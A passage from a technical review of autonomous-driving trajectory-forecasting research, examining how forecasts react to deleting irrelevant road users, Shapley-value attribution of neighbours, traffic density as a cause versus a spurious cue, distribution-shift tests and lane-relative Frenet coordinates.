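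Deleting causal agents checks the method, since forecasts should change when a real influence disappears. The error is harder to interpret here because the score still compares forecasts with the recorded path, which the driver might not have taken in the altered scene. Even so, the error fell in 42.7% of these scenes.

Roelofs and colleagues also compared the forecasts before and after deletion directly, to avoid relying on the recorded path. They split the ground into squares half a metre wide, then divided the number of squares that both sets of forecasts crossed by the number that at least one set crossed. By this measure too, deleting an equal number of non-causal agents had the smallest effect, and deleting all non-causal agents had a much larger effect. The measure doesn't include speeds or probabilities, so it wouldn't show a change if a forecast kept its shape but reached the junction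 two seconds later.

The models were more sensitive to deletions when the vehicle was moving faster. They tended to be less sensitive when the deleted agents were far away, most clearly for Wayformer, but Scene Transformer's predictions could still change greatly after distant deletions. The researchers suspect this is because Scene Transformer places every agent in one coordinate system for the whole scene, instead of measuring positions from the target agent, so distant agents have large coordinate values.

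### Possible explanations

Roelofs and colleagues offer four explanations, which may all be partly right.

A model may overfit by learning accidental patterns in the training data, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. Researchers trained one MultiPath++ model for a million steps, although its validation error began to rise after 210,000. In an example scene, the fully trained version forecast an unnecessary slowdown after irrelevant road users were deleted, but the version from step 210,000 did not.

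The effect of training set size fits this explanation. For the MultiPath++ model trained on all agents, Abs(Δ) was 0.448 m with 10% of the training data and 0.226 m with all of it. As a share of the original error, it fell from 37% to 25%. More data removes patterns that arise by chance in a small sample, so at least some of the sensitivity probably came from those patterns. It would not remove a correlation that is real at the recorded sites, like the crowding cue in the two-site worked example.

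Distribution shift could explain why sensitivity grew with the number of deletions, since a street scene with 87% of its road users removed may be unlike anything in the training data. A model could then fail the test without having learned a shortcut, because it had seen few scenes that empty. Navarro and colleagues used the same labels to empty the most crowded scenes, and measured an average minADE about 24% higher on the emptied scenes than on the validation scenes.

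All the models received a detailed map, but some forecasts broke the rules of the road once the non-causal agents were deleted. A row of parked cars shows where the edge of the road is, and crossing traffic shows where the lanes run, so a model can infer the drivable area from other agents instead of the map. This would be a true shortcut, and it would fail on empty streets in ordinary use. The evidence consists of selected examples.

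Deleting a few agents can change which manoeuvres a model forecasts. A model trained only on the best of its six forecasts must divide the six among possible manoeuvres and speeds, with no guarantee that each plausible manoeuvre gets one. After a deletion, for instance, a forecast of a right turn may be replaced by another speed for driving straight on. Roelofs and colleagues traced some of their largest failures to this instability. The training loss is mainly at fault, so better information about which neighbours matter would not necessarily fix it.

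The experiments do not measure how much each of these causes contributes. The 25–38% figures therefore measure sensitivity to deletion, and only an unknown part of that sensitivity comes from spurious correlations.

### Deleting agents during training

If emptied scenes are unfamiliar to a model, one remedy is to include some in its training. Roelofs and colleagues did this with the MultiPath++ model trained on all agents, by randomly deleting agents whose paths it did not have to forecast. They tried deletion probabilities of 10%, 50% and 80%, and 10% worked best.

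| Training | minADE before (m) | minADE after (m) | Abs(Δ) (m) | Abs(Δ) as a share of minADE before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.900 | 0.945 | 0.226 | 25.1% |
| Random deletion of any such agent | 0.948 | 0.988 | 0.209 | 22.0% |
| Random deletion of static ones only | 0.819 | 0.837 | 0.183 | 22.3% |

Deleting agents of any kind reduced sensitivity but made the forecasts less accurate. Some of the deleted agents would have been causal, so the model had to learn to forecast a driver's reaction to someone missing from its input. Deleting only static agents avoided most of this problem, lowering Abs(Δ) by 19% and the error on unaltered scenes by 9%. The method needs no human labels, since a program can find the agents that never move.

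The researchers also used the labels to randomly delete non-causal agents from about 30,000 labelled scenes, which they added to the training data. A model trained with the same additional scenes but no deletions had a minADE of 0.395 m and an Abs(Δ) of 0.150 m. With the deletions, these fell to 0.373 m and 0.138 m. Abs(Δ) hardly changed as a share of minADE, from 38% to 37%. Using the labels brought a smaller improvement than the simple rule about static agents, although the two experiments used different versions of the model and different data. Neither comparison includes the variation between training runs, so small differences may be noise.

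### Indirect and joint influence

Researchers at EPFL and two other universities have questioned whether the deleted agents were really irrelevant. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, define the effect of a group of agents *R* as the average distance between the target's path with the group present, *y*, and its path without them, *y_R*:

*E_R* = ‖*y* − *y_R*‖

The Waymo test assumes that *E_R* is zero when *R* contains all the non-causal agents. Rahimi and colleagues give two reasons why it might not be.

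The labels leave out indirect influence. In one example, an elderly pedestrian makes a second pedestrian change course, which forces a third to slow down, even though the first and third never come near each other. The queue in the labelling instructions is a similar case. Suppose the Waymo vehicle is waiting in a queue and the test deletes every car except the one directly in front. That car now has an open road ahead, so it is reasonable to forecast that both vehicles will soon move off. The test would count that forecast as an error because the Waymo vehicle stayed still in the recording.

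Agents can also matter as a group when none of them matters alone. If two pedestrians are standing side by side in the road, the way stays blocked until both are removed. Rahimi and colleagues found that the target in simulated scenes often changed its path when they removed more than two individually irrelevant neighbours.

It is uncertain how much this affected the Waymo labels. Roelofs and colleagues knew of the problem and used the same two-pedestrian example to criticise computer methods that remove one agent at a time. Most people would probably mark both pedestrians as causal, since both are in the way. But in a less obvious group, such as a line of parked cars that makes a driver keep to the left of the lane, each car might look irrelevant to all five labellers.

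### A simulation with known answers

Real recordings can't show what would have happened without a particular person, so Rahimi and colleagues used ORCA, a program that simulates pedestrians who walk towards goals and avoid collisions. Rerunning a simulation with one person removed shows that person's true effect. They generated 20,000 training scenes and 2,000 test scenes, each with 8 to 18 people in an open area. Each person could react only to nearby people within a 210° field of view.

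They sorted the neighbours by the effect of removing them. Those with an effect below 0.02 were non-causal. Those with an effect above 0.1 were direct causes if the target could see them at some point, and indirect causes otherwise. Rahimi and colleagues then compared each neighbour's true effect with the change in the model's forecast when they deleted that neighbour. For *K* neighbours, the average causal error (ACE) is

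ACE = (1/*K*) Σ_i | ‖*ŷ* − *ŷ_i*‖ − *E_i* |

where *ŷ* is the forecast for the full scene, *ŷ_i* the forecast without neighbour *i*, and *E_i* the true effect of removing that neighbour.

Rahimi and colleagues tested six models and found an ACE of 0.024 to 0.049 for non-causal neighbours, 0.33 to 0.72 for direct causes, and 0.35 to 0.72 for indirect causes. In most cases the models underestimated a neighbour's influence. They conclude that recent models are already partly resilient to irrelevant agents, and that the models' main weakness is underestimating influence, especially when it is indirect.

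The underestimation is well supported within the simulation, but the evidence for resilience is weaker than it looks. A model that ignored every neighbour would have an error below 0.02 for non-causal neighbours, because deleting them would not change its forecast and the true effect is close to zero. It would have large errors for causal neighbours. A low error for non-causal neighbours can therefore result from using all neighbours too little.

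The simulation also lacked much of what may have caused problems in the Waymo test. An average simulated scene had 13 people, of whom only 1.3 were non-causal, whereas 87% of the agents in a Waymo scene are non-causal. The simulated scenes had no roads or parked cars from which a model could infer the drivable area. The models made a single forecast, so they could not drop one manoeuvre in favour of another. Most importantly, Rahimi and colleagues deleted one neighbour at a time. Roelofs and colleagues had also found that small deletions had small effects, so the two results are compatible.

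This criticism doesn't change the original finding that forecasts changed substantially when most road users were deleted. It does weaken the claim that the forecasts should have stayed the same, particularly in queues and dense traffic, where the deleted road users may have had an indirect influence. But indirect influence cannot explain a predicted right turn in the middle of a straight road, or a predicted slowdown caused by emptying the road.

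Rahimi and colleagues' results also give a reason for caution about deleting agents during training. They trained AutoBot on a mixture of simulated and real data, deleting agents from the simulated scenes, and tested it on ETH-UCY. When the mixture included all the real training data, the average displacement error was 0.508 m with deletions and 0.507 m without them. The simulated scenes contained so few non-causal people that there was little to delete.

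### Measuring each neighbour's contribution

Deleting whole groups does not reveal which agents were responsible. To find out, Jost and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. They used these instead of the weights *α_ij* in an attention-based model, citing earlier research showing that attention weights often do not match how important an input is.

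The Shapley value of a neighbour is the average change in the model's error when that neighbour joins the scene, taken over every order in which the neighbours could be added:

φ_i = Σ_S [|*S*|! (|*N*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*N*|!] × (*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*))

Here *N* is the set of all neighbours, *S* runs over every group of neighbours that does not include *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the error when the model receives only the neighbours in *S*. A negative value means the neighbour improves the forecast.

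In an invented example, a target car has two neighbours, a car in front and a parked van. The model's error is 2.0 m with neither, 1.2 m with only the front car, 2.2 m with only the van and 1.6 m with both. Adding the front car lowers the error by 0.8 m if it is added first and by 0.6 m if it is added after the van, so its Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is −0.7 m. Adding the van raises the error by 0.2 m if it is added first and by 0.4 m if it is added after the front car, so its value is +0.3 m, and the model predicts better without it. The two values add up to −0.4 m, the total change from 2.0 m to 1.6 m.

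An exact calculation needs a forecast for every possible group of neighbours, which means almost 17 million forecasts for a scene with 24 neighbours. Jost and colleagues therefore describe an approximation that randomly samples the orders in which neighbours are added. They mainly measured error with the negative log-likelihood, which is high when a model gives the true path a low probability.

*You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021) had already used this technique, with Shapley values, to compare the contribution of the target's own past path with that of its neighbours. According to Jost and colleagues, it found that the past path contributed most and the neighbours little. Random dummy agents received nearly the same scores as real neighbours. In newer models, however, Jost and colleagues find that individual neighbours have considerable effects, many of them harmful.

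### Helpful and harmful neighbours

Jost and colleagues call a neighbour with a negative Shapley value a Super Agent and one that makes the forecast worse a Confounding Agent. "Confounding" is used more loosely here than in causal graphs, since a Confounding Agent need not be a common cause of anything. Their insertion test starts with no neighbours and adds them one by one, from the most helpful to the most harmful. The error follows a U-shaped curve, falling at first and then rising as the harmful neighbours enter.

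They report minADE at three points on this curve. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of the improvement from the helpful neighbours that is lost when the others are added.

| Model and dataset | No neighbours (m) | Helpful neighbours only (m) | All neighbours (m) | Improvement lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet, nuScenes | 1.116 | 0.961 | 1.053 | 59% |
| LAformer, nuScenes | 1.024 | 0.882 | 0.948 | 46% |
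| BeTop, Waymo (joint forecasts) | 1.221 | 0.912 | 0.988 | 25% |
| MTR, Waymo | 0.893 | 0.695 | 0.700 | 3% |
| EDA, Waymo | 0.841 | 0.667 | 0.673 | 3% |

The paper describes the helpful and harmful contributions as nearly cancelling out. This is fair for QEANet, but on Waymo data, including every neighbour hardly reduced the accuracy of MTR and EDA. Removing all the neighbours raised their errors by about a quarter, so both models clearly benefited from them.

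Part of the difference may come from overfitting. nuScenes is a small dataset, and QEANet's harmful neighbours had a much stronger effect on the validation scenes than on the training scenes. But dataset size cannot explain the whole difference, because BeTop was trained on the full Waymo dataset and still lost a quarter of the improvement. BeTop's task was harder, as it had to forecast two interacting agents together.

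The figures for helpful neighbours are also better than any real system could achieve. Jost and colleagues identified these neighbours by comparing the forecasts with the path the target later took, which isn't available when a vehicle has to make a forecast. This selection would lower the error even if every neighbour only shifted the forecast at random, since some shifts would happen to go in the right direction. The gap between the last two columns of errors is therefore an upper estimate of the error that a better model could avoid.

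### Disagreement between training runs

If a neighbour helps the prediction because it influences the target, it should help in every well-trained copy of the model. Jost and colleagues checked this with QEANet on nuScenes by counting in how many of five repetitions each neighbour helped.

Across five runs of the same trained model with different random numbers at the forecasting stage, most neighbours were consistently helpful or consistently harmful, so the Shapley values were not just noise from the forecasting process. But across five models trained from different random starting points, with the same architecture and data, the pattern of agreement about which neighbours were helpful was close to what chance would produce. If each neighbour had an even chance of being helpful in each model, all five would agree on only one neighbour in sixteen.

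This disagreement between the five models is stronger evidence of unreliable cues than the insertion test. The traffic was the same in every case, so a neighbour's real influence on the target could not have varied between training runs. The models had similar overall accuracy, with a standard deviation in minADE of only 0.010 m, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the disagreement.

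Jost and colleagues also compared MTR's Shapley values with the human labels from the Waymo test. Causal agents were only slightly more likely than chance to be helpful, and many of them made the forecasts worse. Non-causal agents were helpful about as often as expected by chance. The researchers conclude that the model does not prioritize the causal agents.

Their own repetition of the deletion test makes that conclusion look too strong. They deleted either all the causal or all the non-causal agents and measured Abs(Δ) as a share of the original error:

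| Model | Causal agents deleted | Non-causal agents deleted |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 61.7% ± 6.3% | 12.7% ± 1.7% |
| EDA | 72.7% ± 1.5% | 17.0% ± 0.4% |

For the 2022 models, deleting causal agents had almost the same effect as deleting non-causal agents. For MTR and EDA, deleting causal agents had more than four times the effect of deleting non-causal ones, even though there are far fewer causal agents. The two models' sensitivity to non-causal agents was also lower than the 25–38% that Roelofs and colleagues had measured, although Jost and colleagues trained them on only a fifth of the Waymo data. A training method that compresses the information about neighbours reduced this sensitivity a little further, to 11.6% and 14.8%.

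The two findings are compatible because the comparison with the labels counts how often a neighbour improves the forecast, while the deletion test measures how much the error changes. MTR's forecasts depend heavily on the agents that influence the driver, but the model often mispredicts how the driver will respond to them. For example, a driver may slow down for a cyclist or overtake, and a model that predicts the wrong one will have a larger error than if the cyclist had been missing from its input.

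## Traffic density as a cause of motion and as a misleading cue

Liu and colleagues listed the density of agents in a scene as a spurious feature. But traffic engineers have used density to predict speed since the 1930s, because drivers slow down as a road fills up. The two positions are compatible because the two groups count different things.

### Speed, density and the car in front

In 1935, the American engineer Bruce Greenshields proposed a simple formula for the effect of density on speed:

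*v* = *v_f* (1 − *k*/*k_j*)

Here *v* is the average speed, *k* is the density in vehicles per kilometre, *v_f* is the speed on an empty road and *k_j* is the density at which traffic comes to a standstill. For a single lane with *v_f* = 100 km/h and *k_j* = 150 vehicles/km, the formula gives 100 × (1 − 0.2) = 80 km/h at 30 vehicles/km and 100 × (1 − 0.6) = 40 km/h at 90 vehicles/km. Real traffic follows this linear relationship only roughly. *Highway traffic data* (Kruber, Wurst and colleagues, 2019) examines how density, flow and speed depend on each other in highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways.

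The effect is large enough to matter for forecasting. Over Waymo's eight-second horizon, a car covers 178 m at 80 km/h and 89 m at 40 km/h. But the target's current speed, which the model receives as input, already provides most of this information because it reflects the surrounding traffic. Density can add information when the speed is about to change, such as when a car approaches the back of a queue.

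Drivers also don't respond to vehicles per kilometre as such. In a single lane, density is the inverse of the average spacing *s*, the distance from one front bumper to the next. A density of 30 vehicles/km means a spacing of 33 m, and 90 vehicles/km means 11 m. Substituting 1/*s* for *k* turns the formula into

*v* = *v_f* (1 − *s_j*/*s*)

where *s_j* is the spacing in a stationary queue, here 6.7 m. The speeds are the same as before, but now they depend on the distance to the car in front. Fifty more cars on the opposite carriageway would leave both *s* and *v* unchanged.

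### What a count of agents includes

The number of agents in a recorded scene differs from the density in Greenshields' formula because it includes parked cars, people on the pavement and traffic on other carriageways. Two streets may have 60 agents each, one because of a traffic jam and the other because of a supermarket car park, but drivers on the second street have no reason to slow down. The count may still correlate with slow driving in the training data, because busy districts have both more parked cars and more queues. That makes the count a spurious feature, even though the spacing between vehicles does affect their speed.

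Chandra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2018) made a similar distinction in *TraPHic*, a forecasting model for dense traffic in Asian cities, where cars, rickshaws, scooters, pedestrians and animals share the road. They define density as the number of agents in a video frame or per kilometre of road, and count more than 100 per kilometre as high. They use "traffic concentration" for the number of agents in a small area around one location. Their model receives the concentration at each agent's position and learns separate weights for neighbours in a half-ellipse in front of the agent. They reason that drivers in dense traffic react to a few important neighbours. For example, a driver has to respond to a motorcyclist who suddenly cuts in front before responding to anyone else nearby.

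*How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?* (2023), a study of intersections, separates three measures of the traffic within a set radius of the target. The first is a plain count. The second gives each neighbour a weight that falls with its distance *d_j*:

density = Σ_j exp(−λ *d_j*)

With λ = 0.1 per metre, a car 5 m away adds 0.61, while ten cars 50 m away together add 0.07. The third measure projects each neighbour forward at its current velocity and scores how close it would come to the target over the next few seconds. This measure is closest to what a driver responds to, because a car 30 m away on a collision course matters more than a parked car 10 m away.

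Vishnu, Abhinav and colleagues (2023) argue in *Improving Multi-agent Trajectory Prediction using Traffic States on Interactive Driving Scenarios* that drivers base their decisions on the overall state of traffic at an intersection as well as on the vehicles around them. A driver may hold back from a junction, for example, because the exit on the far side is blocked. Even then, the cause is the vehicles blocking the exit, and cars in a car park beside the junction would still be irrelevant. Vehicles well beyond the car in front can therefore affect a driver's decision, but the total number of vehicles is still not a cause.

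### Changing the count and keeping the neighbours

An experimenter can test which kind of density a model uses by changing the number of agents without changing the relevant neighbours. A second test moves a relevant neighbour but keeps the number of agents the same. The table applies both tests to an invented scene, with speeds from Greenshields' formula.

| Scene | Spacing to the car in front | Parked cars nearby | Expected speed |
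|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33 m | 5 | 80 km/h |
| More parked cars | 33 m | 65 | 80 km/h |
| Closer car in front | 11 m | 5 | 40 km/h |

A model that has learned to slow down in crowded scenes will predict too low a speed in the second scene and miss the slowdown in the third. Both tests are necessary because a model that ignored every neighbour would pass the first test.

The deletion experiment of Roelofs and colleagues is a version of the first test, but it removed so many agents that the resulting scenes may have been unlike any in the training data. A gentler version would keep the number of agents within the range common in training, for example by reducing it from 90 to 50. If the forecasts still changed, the unfamiliarity of the scenes would be a less likely explanation.

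### Holding out the scenes with the most bystanders

Navarro and colleagues combined deletion with a split of the data by the number of irrelevant agents. They used the human labels from *CausalAgents* to count these agents in each of about 45,000 Waymo scenes. The count ranged from zero to about 500, while the number of relevant agents reached only about 50. They tested the models on the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant agents, after masking those agents, and trained and validated them on the remaining scenes, which were left unchanged. The number of relevant agents per scene had a similar distribution in the training, validation and test sets.

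The table compares errors on the validation scenes with those on the held-out scenes. A predicted collision means that a forecast path comes within 0.25 m of another agent's recorded path.

| Model | minFDE (m) | Change in minFDE | Miss rate | Predicted collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, own track only | 11.36 → 12.76 | +12% | 66.8% → 74.7% | 3.7% → 3.3% |
| AutoBot | 2.63 → 3.34 | +27% | 38.0% → 51.0% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
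| Scene Transformer | 4.43 → 5.45 | +23% | 50.5% → 65.9% | 7.4% → 4.9% |
| Wayformer | 2.43 → 2.94 | +21% | 41.4% → 53.5% | 6.7% → 4.2% |
| MTR | 3.24 → 3.93 | +21% | 39.9% → 50.1% | 5.7% → 3.5% |

With a random split, no model's minFDE changed by more than 1.3%. The increases of 21% to 27% are therefore due to something about the held-out scenes, and there are at least two possible explanations. The models may have relied on the background agents that were missing, or the scenes may have been harder to forecast anyway.

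The reference model's error rose by 12% even though masking other agents cannot affect that model, so scene difficulty explains some of the increase. If harder scenes raised every model's error by the same proportion, an increase of 8% to 13% would remain unexplained for the four transformers (for AutoBot, 1.27/1.12 = 1.13). That assumption may be wrong, because the reference model's error is three to five times as large as the others' and rose by 1.39 m, more than any transformer's. A model that uses the map may also predict these scenes more or less accurately for reasons unrelated to masking.

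Testing the same crowded scenes with the background agents left in would separate the effect of masking from the effect of the scenes themselves, but Navarro and colleagues do not report that comparison. Roelofs and colleagues did compare the same scenes before and after deleting agents, though not only the most crowded ones, and the average minADE of their six models rose by just 2% to 8%. A good part of the 21–27% increase therefore probably comes from the difficulty of the scenes.

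It is also unclear what the models received at test time. Navarro and colleagues say in their description of the method that the altered versions of the crowded scenes form the test set, so the models would have seen unusually empty streets. But they say in an appendix that the split exposes models to scenes crowded with irrelevant agents, which would be the opposite change. The fall in predicted collisions fits masking better, since hundreds of extra road users should have made near misses more common. If the agents were masked, the experiment tests how models perform when bystanders are missing, not how they perform in a crowd.

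Three of the transformers had 34% to 39% fewer predicted collisions even though their paths were further from the truth, so the fall in collisions also does not show that the forecasts were safer. Masked agents probably do not count as possible collision partners, so a forecast that hit a parked car in the original scene could pass through the same space without being counted as a collision.

This also affects the paper's summary scores. Navarro and colleagues calculate a stability score by comparing a model's errors under a shift with its errors under the random split, averaged over five measures that include the collision rate. A score of 1 means no overall loss. MTR scores 0.991 on the background-agent split, even though its minFDE rose by 21%. Without the collision rate, its score would be about 0.93.

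With only one training run per model and split, random variation could easily explain the gap between 21% and 27%, but it is unlikely to explain an increase of over 20% in all four transformers. AutoBot's results vary widely between runs, and its errors also follow an odd pattern. Its average error over the whole forecast is almost as large as its final error (2.47 m and 2.63 m on the validation scenes). For the other transformers, the average is little more than a third of the final error, as expected when errors grow with time.

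### Safety relevance and road layout

Navarro and colleagues made two more splits of the same scenes. One holds out the 15% with the highest safety relevance, using a score adapted from Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023). The score measures hidden danger, based on what would have happened if road users had not taken precautions. An uneventful scene in which a driver avoids a collision by braking early can therefore score highly. Navarro and colleagues recalculated the score from the point of view of the Waymo vehicle.

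The other split holds out unusual road layouts. A program turns each map into a graph of connected road elements, summarises its shape as a list of numbers and sorts the scenes into ten clusters. The most distinct clusters, mostly straight corridors, form the test set.

| Model | Change in minFDE, random split | Most background agents, masked | High safety relevance | Unusual road layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
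| Reference model, own track only | +1.2% | +12.3% | +3.0% | −4.6% |
| AutoBot | −0.7% | +27.4% | +21.2% | +36.6% |
| Scene Transformer | +1.3% | +23.2% | +8.1% | +17.5% |
| Wayformer | +0.9% | +21.3% | +11.5% | +8.0% |
| MTR | +0.2% | +21.3% | +10.6% | +7.6% |

On the safety split, distance errors grew less than on the background-agent split, but predicted collisions rose by 21% to 45% in the four transformers. In MTR, for example, they rose from 5.5% to 7.0% of scenes. This comparison is easier to interpret because it involves no masked agents. However, the scenes contain more opportunities for a collision, and even the reference model's rate rose by 8%.

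The scenes with the most bystanders are seldom the ones with the greatest safety relevance. Only about 2% of the scenes in either test set also appear in the other, compared with the 15% expected by chance. A model or test designer that used the number of agents as a measure of danger would therefore focus on the wrong scenes, at least in this dataset.

### Training at one density and testing at another

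A more direct experiment would train a model on light traffic and test it on heavy traffic, or the reverse. Few studies of vehicles have done this, although some of the oldest datasets are well suited to it. NGSIM, a set of American highway recordings, has 15-minute segments of mild, moderate and congested traffic. Like much work on highways, *PiP* (2020) pooled all the trajectories and assigned 70% to training, so every level of congestion could appear in both the training and test data.

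In other highway research, Wirthmüller, Schlechtriemen and colleagues (2020) studied how traffic density affects a model that forecasts sideways movement, such as lane changes, and concluded that density is highly relevant to improving forecasts. This fits the account above, since vehicles on a motorway carriageway mostly constrain each other. The finding is not evidence that counting agents would help on a city street lined with parked cars.

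Researchers studying dense mixed traffic have mostly compared models on the same kind of data. Chandra and colleagues report 30% lower error than earlier methods on dense traffic, and about the same error as those methods on the sparser NGSIM recordings. This shows that a model's design can matter more in dense traffic, but not how a model trained at one density performs at the other. The follow-up, *RobustTP* (2019), warns that its method may not generalise to all forms of dense, mixed traffic.

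*Human Trajectory Forecasting with Explainable Behavioral Uncertainty* (2023) used trained models to simulate pedestrian crowds much denser than those in the training data and counted collisions between the simulated people. Rahimi and colleagues also tested denser crowds in simulation, but neither experiment involved vehicles.

#### Busy and quiet periods at the same intersections

*INT2* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test on recorded vehicles. They recorded 16 intersections in a large city with cameras and lidar on poles, and separated busy periods from quiet ones at the same intersections, so the road layout stays the same. They defined "rush hour" as the 40% of the data with the most interactions between road users, which fell mainly between 7 and 9 in the morning and 5 and 8 in the evening. The label therefore measures how often road users interact, not simply how many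 are present.

Yan and colleagues trained a model called M2I on each period and tested it on both. The table shows its minFDE over eight seconds when it forecast each road user separately.

| Road users scored | Test period | Trained on the same period (m) | Trained on the other period (m) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting vehicles | Busy | 4.70 | 4.84 | +3% |
| Vehicles meeting vehicles | Quiet | 5.38 | 5.44 | +1% |
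| Vehicles meeting cyclists | Busy | 6.22 | 6.19 | 0% |
| Vehicles meeting cyclists | Quiet | 6.65 | 6.94 | +4% |
| Vehicles meeting pedestrians | Busy | 10.12 | 9.60 | −5% |
| Vehicles meeting pedestrians | Quiet | 10.09 | 12.33 | +22% |
| Pedestrians meeting vehicles | Busy | 2.05 | 2.30 | +12% |
| Pedestrians meeting vehicles | Quiet | 2.23 | 2.56 | +15% |

Each comparison uses the same test scenes for both models, so harder scenes cannot explain the changes. Using the same scenes matters because distance errors grow with speed. Misjudging a car's speed by 5% produces an error of 8.9 m after eight seconds at 80 km/h, but 4.4 m at 40 km/h. Slower traffic may be why prediction errors for vehicles meeting other vehicles were lower in the busy periods than in the quiet ones.

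For encounters between vehicles, the change of period made little difference. The largest loss occurred when a model trained on busy periods forecast vehicles meeting pedestrians in quiet ones, the opposite of the sparse-to-dense failure one might fear most. M2I can also forecast the road user who yields, using the predicted path of the one who goes first. On that task, the same change of training data raised the vehicles' error by only 2%, from 5.41 m to 5.50 m. The two tasks are not scored on the same road users, but the contrast suggests that the model had trouble predicting who would give way.

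In the examples that Yan and colleagues plot, models trained on quiet periods erred towards faster and more varied movement, and those trained on busy periods erred towards slower movement. Yan and colleagues attribute this to people driving more aggressively when traffic is light. A model could have learned that difference from real causes, such as smaller gaps, or from the general busyness of the scene. The experiment cannot separate the two because the neighbours that influence a vehicle's motion changed along with the total number in the scene.

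#### Adding cars to recorded scenes

In *HiD2*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) created dense scenes by taking Argoverse 2 scenes with more than 40 agents and adding ten simulated vehicles to each. They trained two models, QCNet and DeMo, on either 50,000 ordinary Argoverse 2 scenes or 50,000 of the new ones, and tested them on 5,000 scenes of each kind.

| Model | Training scenes | minFDE on ordinary scenes (m) | minFDE on synthetic dense scenes (m) |
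|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | Ordinary | 1.573 | 1.701 |
| QCNet | Synthetic dense | 1.584 | 1.537 |
| DeMo | Ordinary | 1.511 | 1.645 |
| DeMo | Synthetic dense | 1.548 | 1.530 |

On the dense scenes, training on similar scenes lowered the error by 10% for QCNet and 7% for DeMo, but on ordinary scenes it raised the error by 1% and 2%, respectively. The improvement may have come partly from learning how the simulated vehicles behave, since the same program generated the training and test scenes.

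The recorded drivers in these scenes follow their original paths regardless of which simulated vehicles the program adds, and the simulated vehicles have to avoid them. Adding vehicles therefore changes the vehicle count without changing how the recorded drivers move. This is close to the test described above, but it makes the scenes risky as training data. A real driver might brake or change lanes for an extra car nearby, and a model trained on drivers who never do so could learn to give such cars too little weight.

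Yang and colleagues also tested on increasingly crowded scenes, where density had little effect. With training only on Argoverse 2, QCNet's minFDE was 1.237 m in scenes with more than 50 agents, 1.257 m with more than 70 and 1.243 m with more than 90. DeMo's rose from 1.320 m to 1.357 m between the first group and the last. The increase was less than 3% for DeMo and almost zero for QCNet, though Yang and colleagues describe it as a clear loss of performance. Differences between the groups look smaller because the groups overlap, with every scene of more than 90 agents also counted in the other two. Adding the synthetic scenes to the training data reduced the error in the most crowded group by 2% for QCNet and 10% for DeMo.

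## Road layouts and recording quirks that models memorise

A street keeps the same shape even as the number of agents on it changes from minute to minute. Cars on a given bend follow much the same curve, so a model can lower its training error by memorising that curve instead of learning that drivers follow their lane. This shortcut fails on a street that bends in a different place.

Driving datasets give a model many chances to memorise road layouts. *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2021) reports that Argoverse, the predecessor of Argoverse 2, covers 290 km of lanes in parts of Pittsburgh and Miami. Argoverse contains about 245,000 scenes, or roughly 850 per kilometre of lane.

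If positions are given in fixed city coordinates, a network can link a location directly to the path that cars usually take there. Most models avoid this by placing the origin at the target vehicle and pointing one axis forward, as Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues (2023) note in *Stay on Track*. This removes the location from the input, but the pattern of lanes around the vehicle remains and can identify a junction almost as well as an address can. A network may learn, for example, that cars end up 40 m ahead and 12 m to the left when the lanes form a particular pattern. That forecast is as accurate on the recorded street as one based on following the lane.

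### Positions along and across the lane

One remedy is to measure positions relative to the lane. In Frenet coordinates, *s* is the distance travelled along the lane's centreline and *d* is the distance to the side of it. Maps store a centreline as a chain of short straight segments. Suppose the segment nearest to the car starts at the point *p* and has direction *u* (a vector of length 1), and the centreline before *p* has length *L*. For a car at *x*,

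*s* = *L* + *u*₁(*x*₁ − *p*₁) + *u*₂(*x*₂ − *p*₂)

*d* = *u*₁(*x*₂ − *p*₂) − *u*₂(*x*₁ − *p*₁)

A positive *d* means that the car is to the left of the centreline.

For example, a centreline runs straight from (0, 0) to (20, 0) and then bends left towards (44, 18). The second segment is 30 m long, so its direction is (24/30, 18/30) = (0.8, 0.6). A car at (27.4, 6.8) is 7.4 m and 6.8 m from the start of that segment along the two axes. Its Frenet coordinates are

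*s* = 20 + 0.8 × 7.4 + 0.6 × 6.8 = 30 m

*d* = 0.8 × 6.8 − 0.6 × 7.4 = 1 m

The table compares this car with one on a straight road, when both drive at 10 m/s.

| Time | Position on the bent road | Position on the straight road | Frenet coordinates on either road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | (27.4, 6.8) | (30, 1) | (30, 1) |
| One second later | (35.4, 12.8) | (40, 1) | (40, 1) |

The two cars move in different directions in ordinary coordinates but identically in Frenet coordinates, so a model trained only on the straight road can forecast both.

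The conversion requires a choice of lane, which is difficult at a junction. Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023), in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*, choose the centreline that best matches the vehicle's past path in position and shape. The conversion also removes the lane's bends, although drivers slow down for them. Hallgarten and colleagues' version keeps this information by giving the model the lane's curvature.

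### Testing on unfamiliar road shapes

Ye and colleagues tested the idea by dividing the original Argoverse scenes by road shape. They computed 21 numbers for each scene, such as the lane's turning angle, and condensed these to two. A clustering algorithm then sorted the scenes into ten groups, which the paper calls domains. Seven domains supplied 143,202 training scenes and 35,800 validation scenes. The other three supplied 66,412 test scenes with road shapes absent from the training data.

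They trained five models, first with ordinary coordinates and then with Frenet coordinates. The table shows minFDE over three seconds, in metres.

| Model | Ordinary: seen → unseen | Rise | Frenet: seen → unseen | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour with map | 1.39 → 3.75 | 170% | 1.72 → 2.02 | 18% |
| LSTM with map | 4.42 → 4.73 | 7% | 4.43 → 4.45 | 0.5% |
| WIMP | 1.12 → 1.25 | 12% | 1.13 → 1.15 | 2% |
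| LaneGCN | 1.10 → 1.16 | 5% | 1.10 → 1.12 | 2% |
| HiVT | 1.21 → 1.38 | 15% | 1.24 → 1.26 | 2% |

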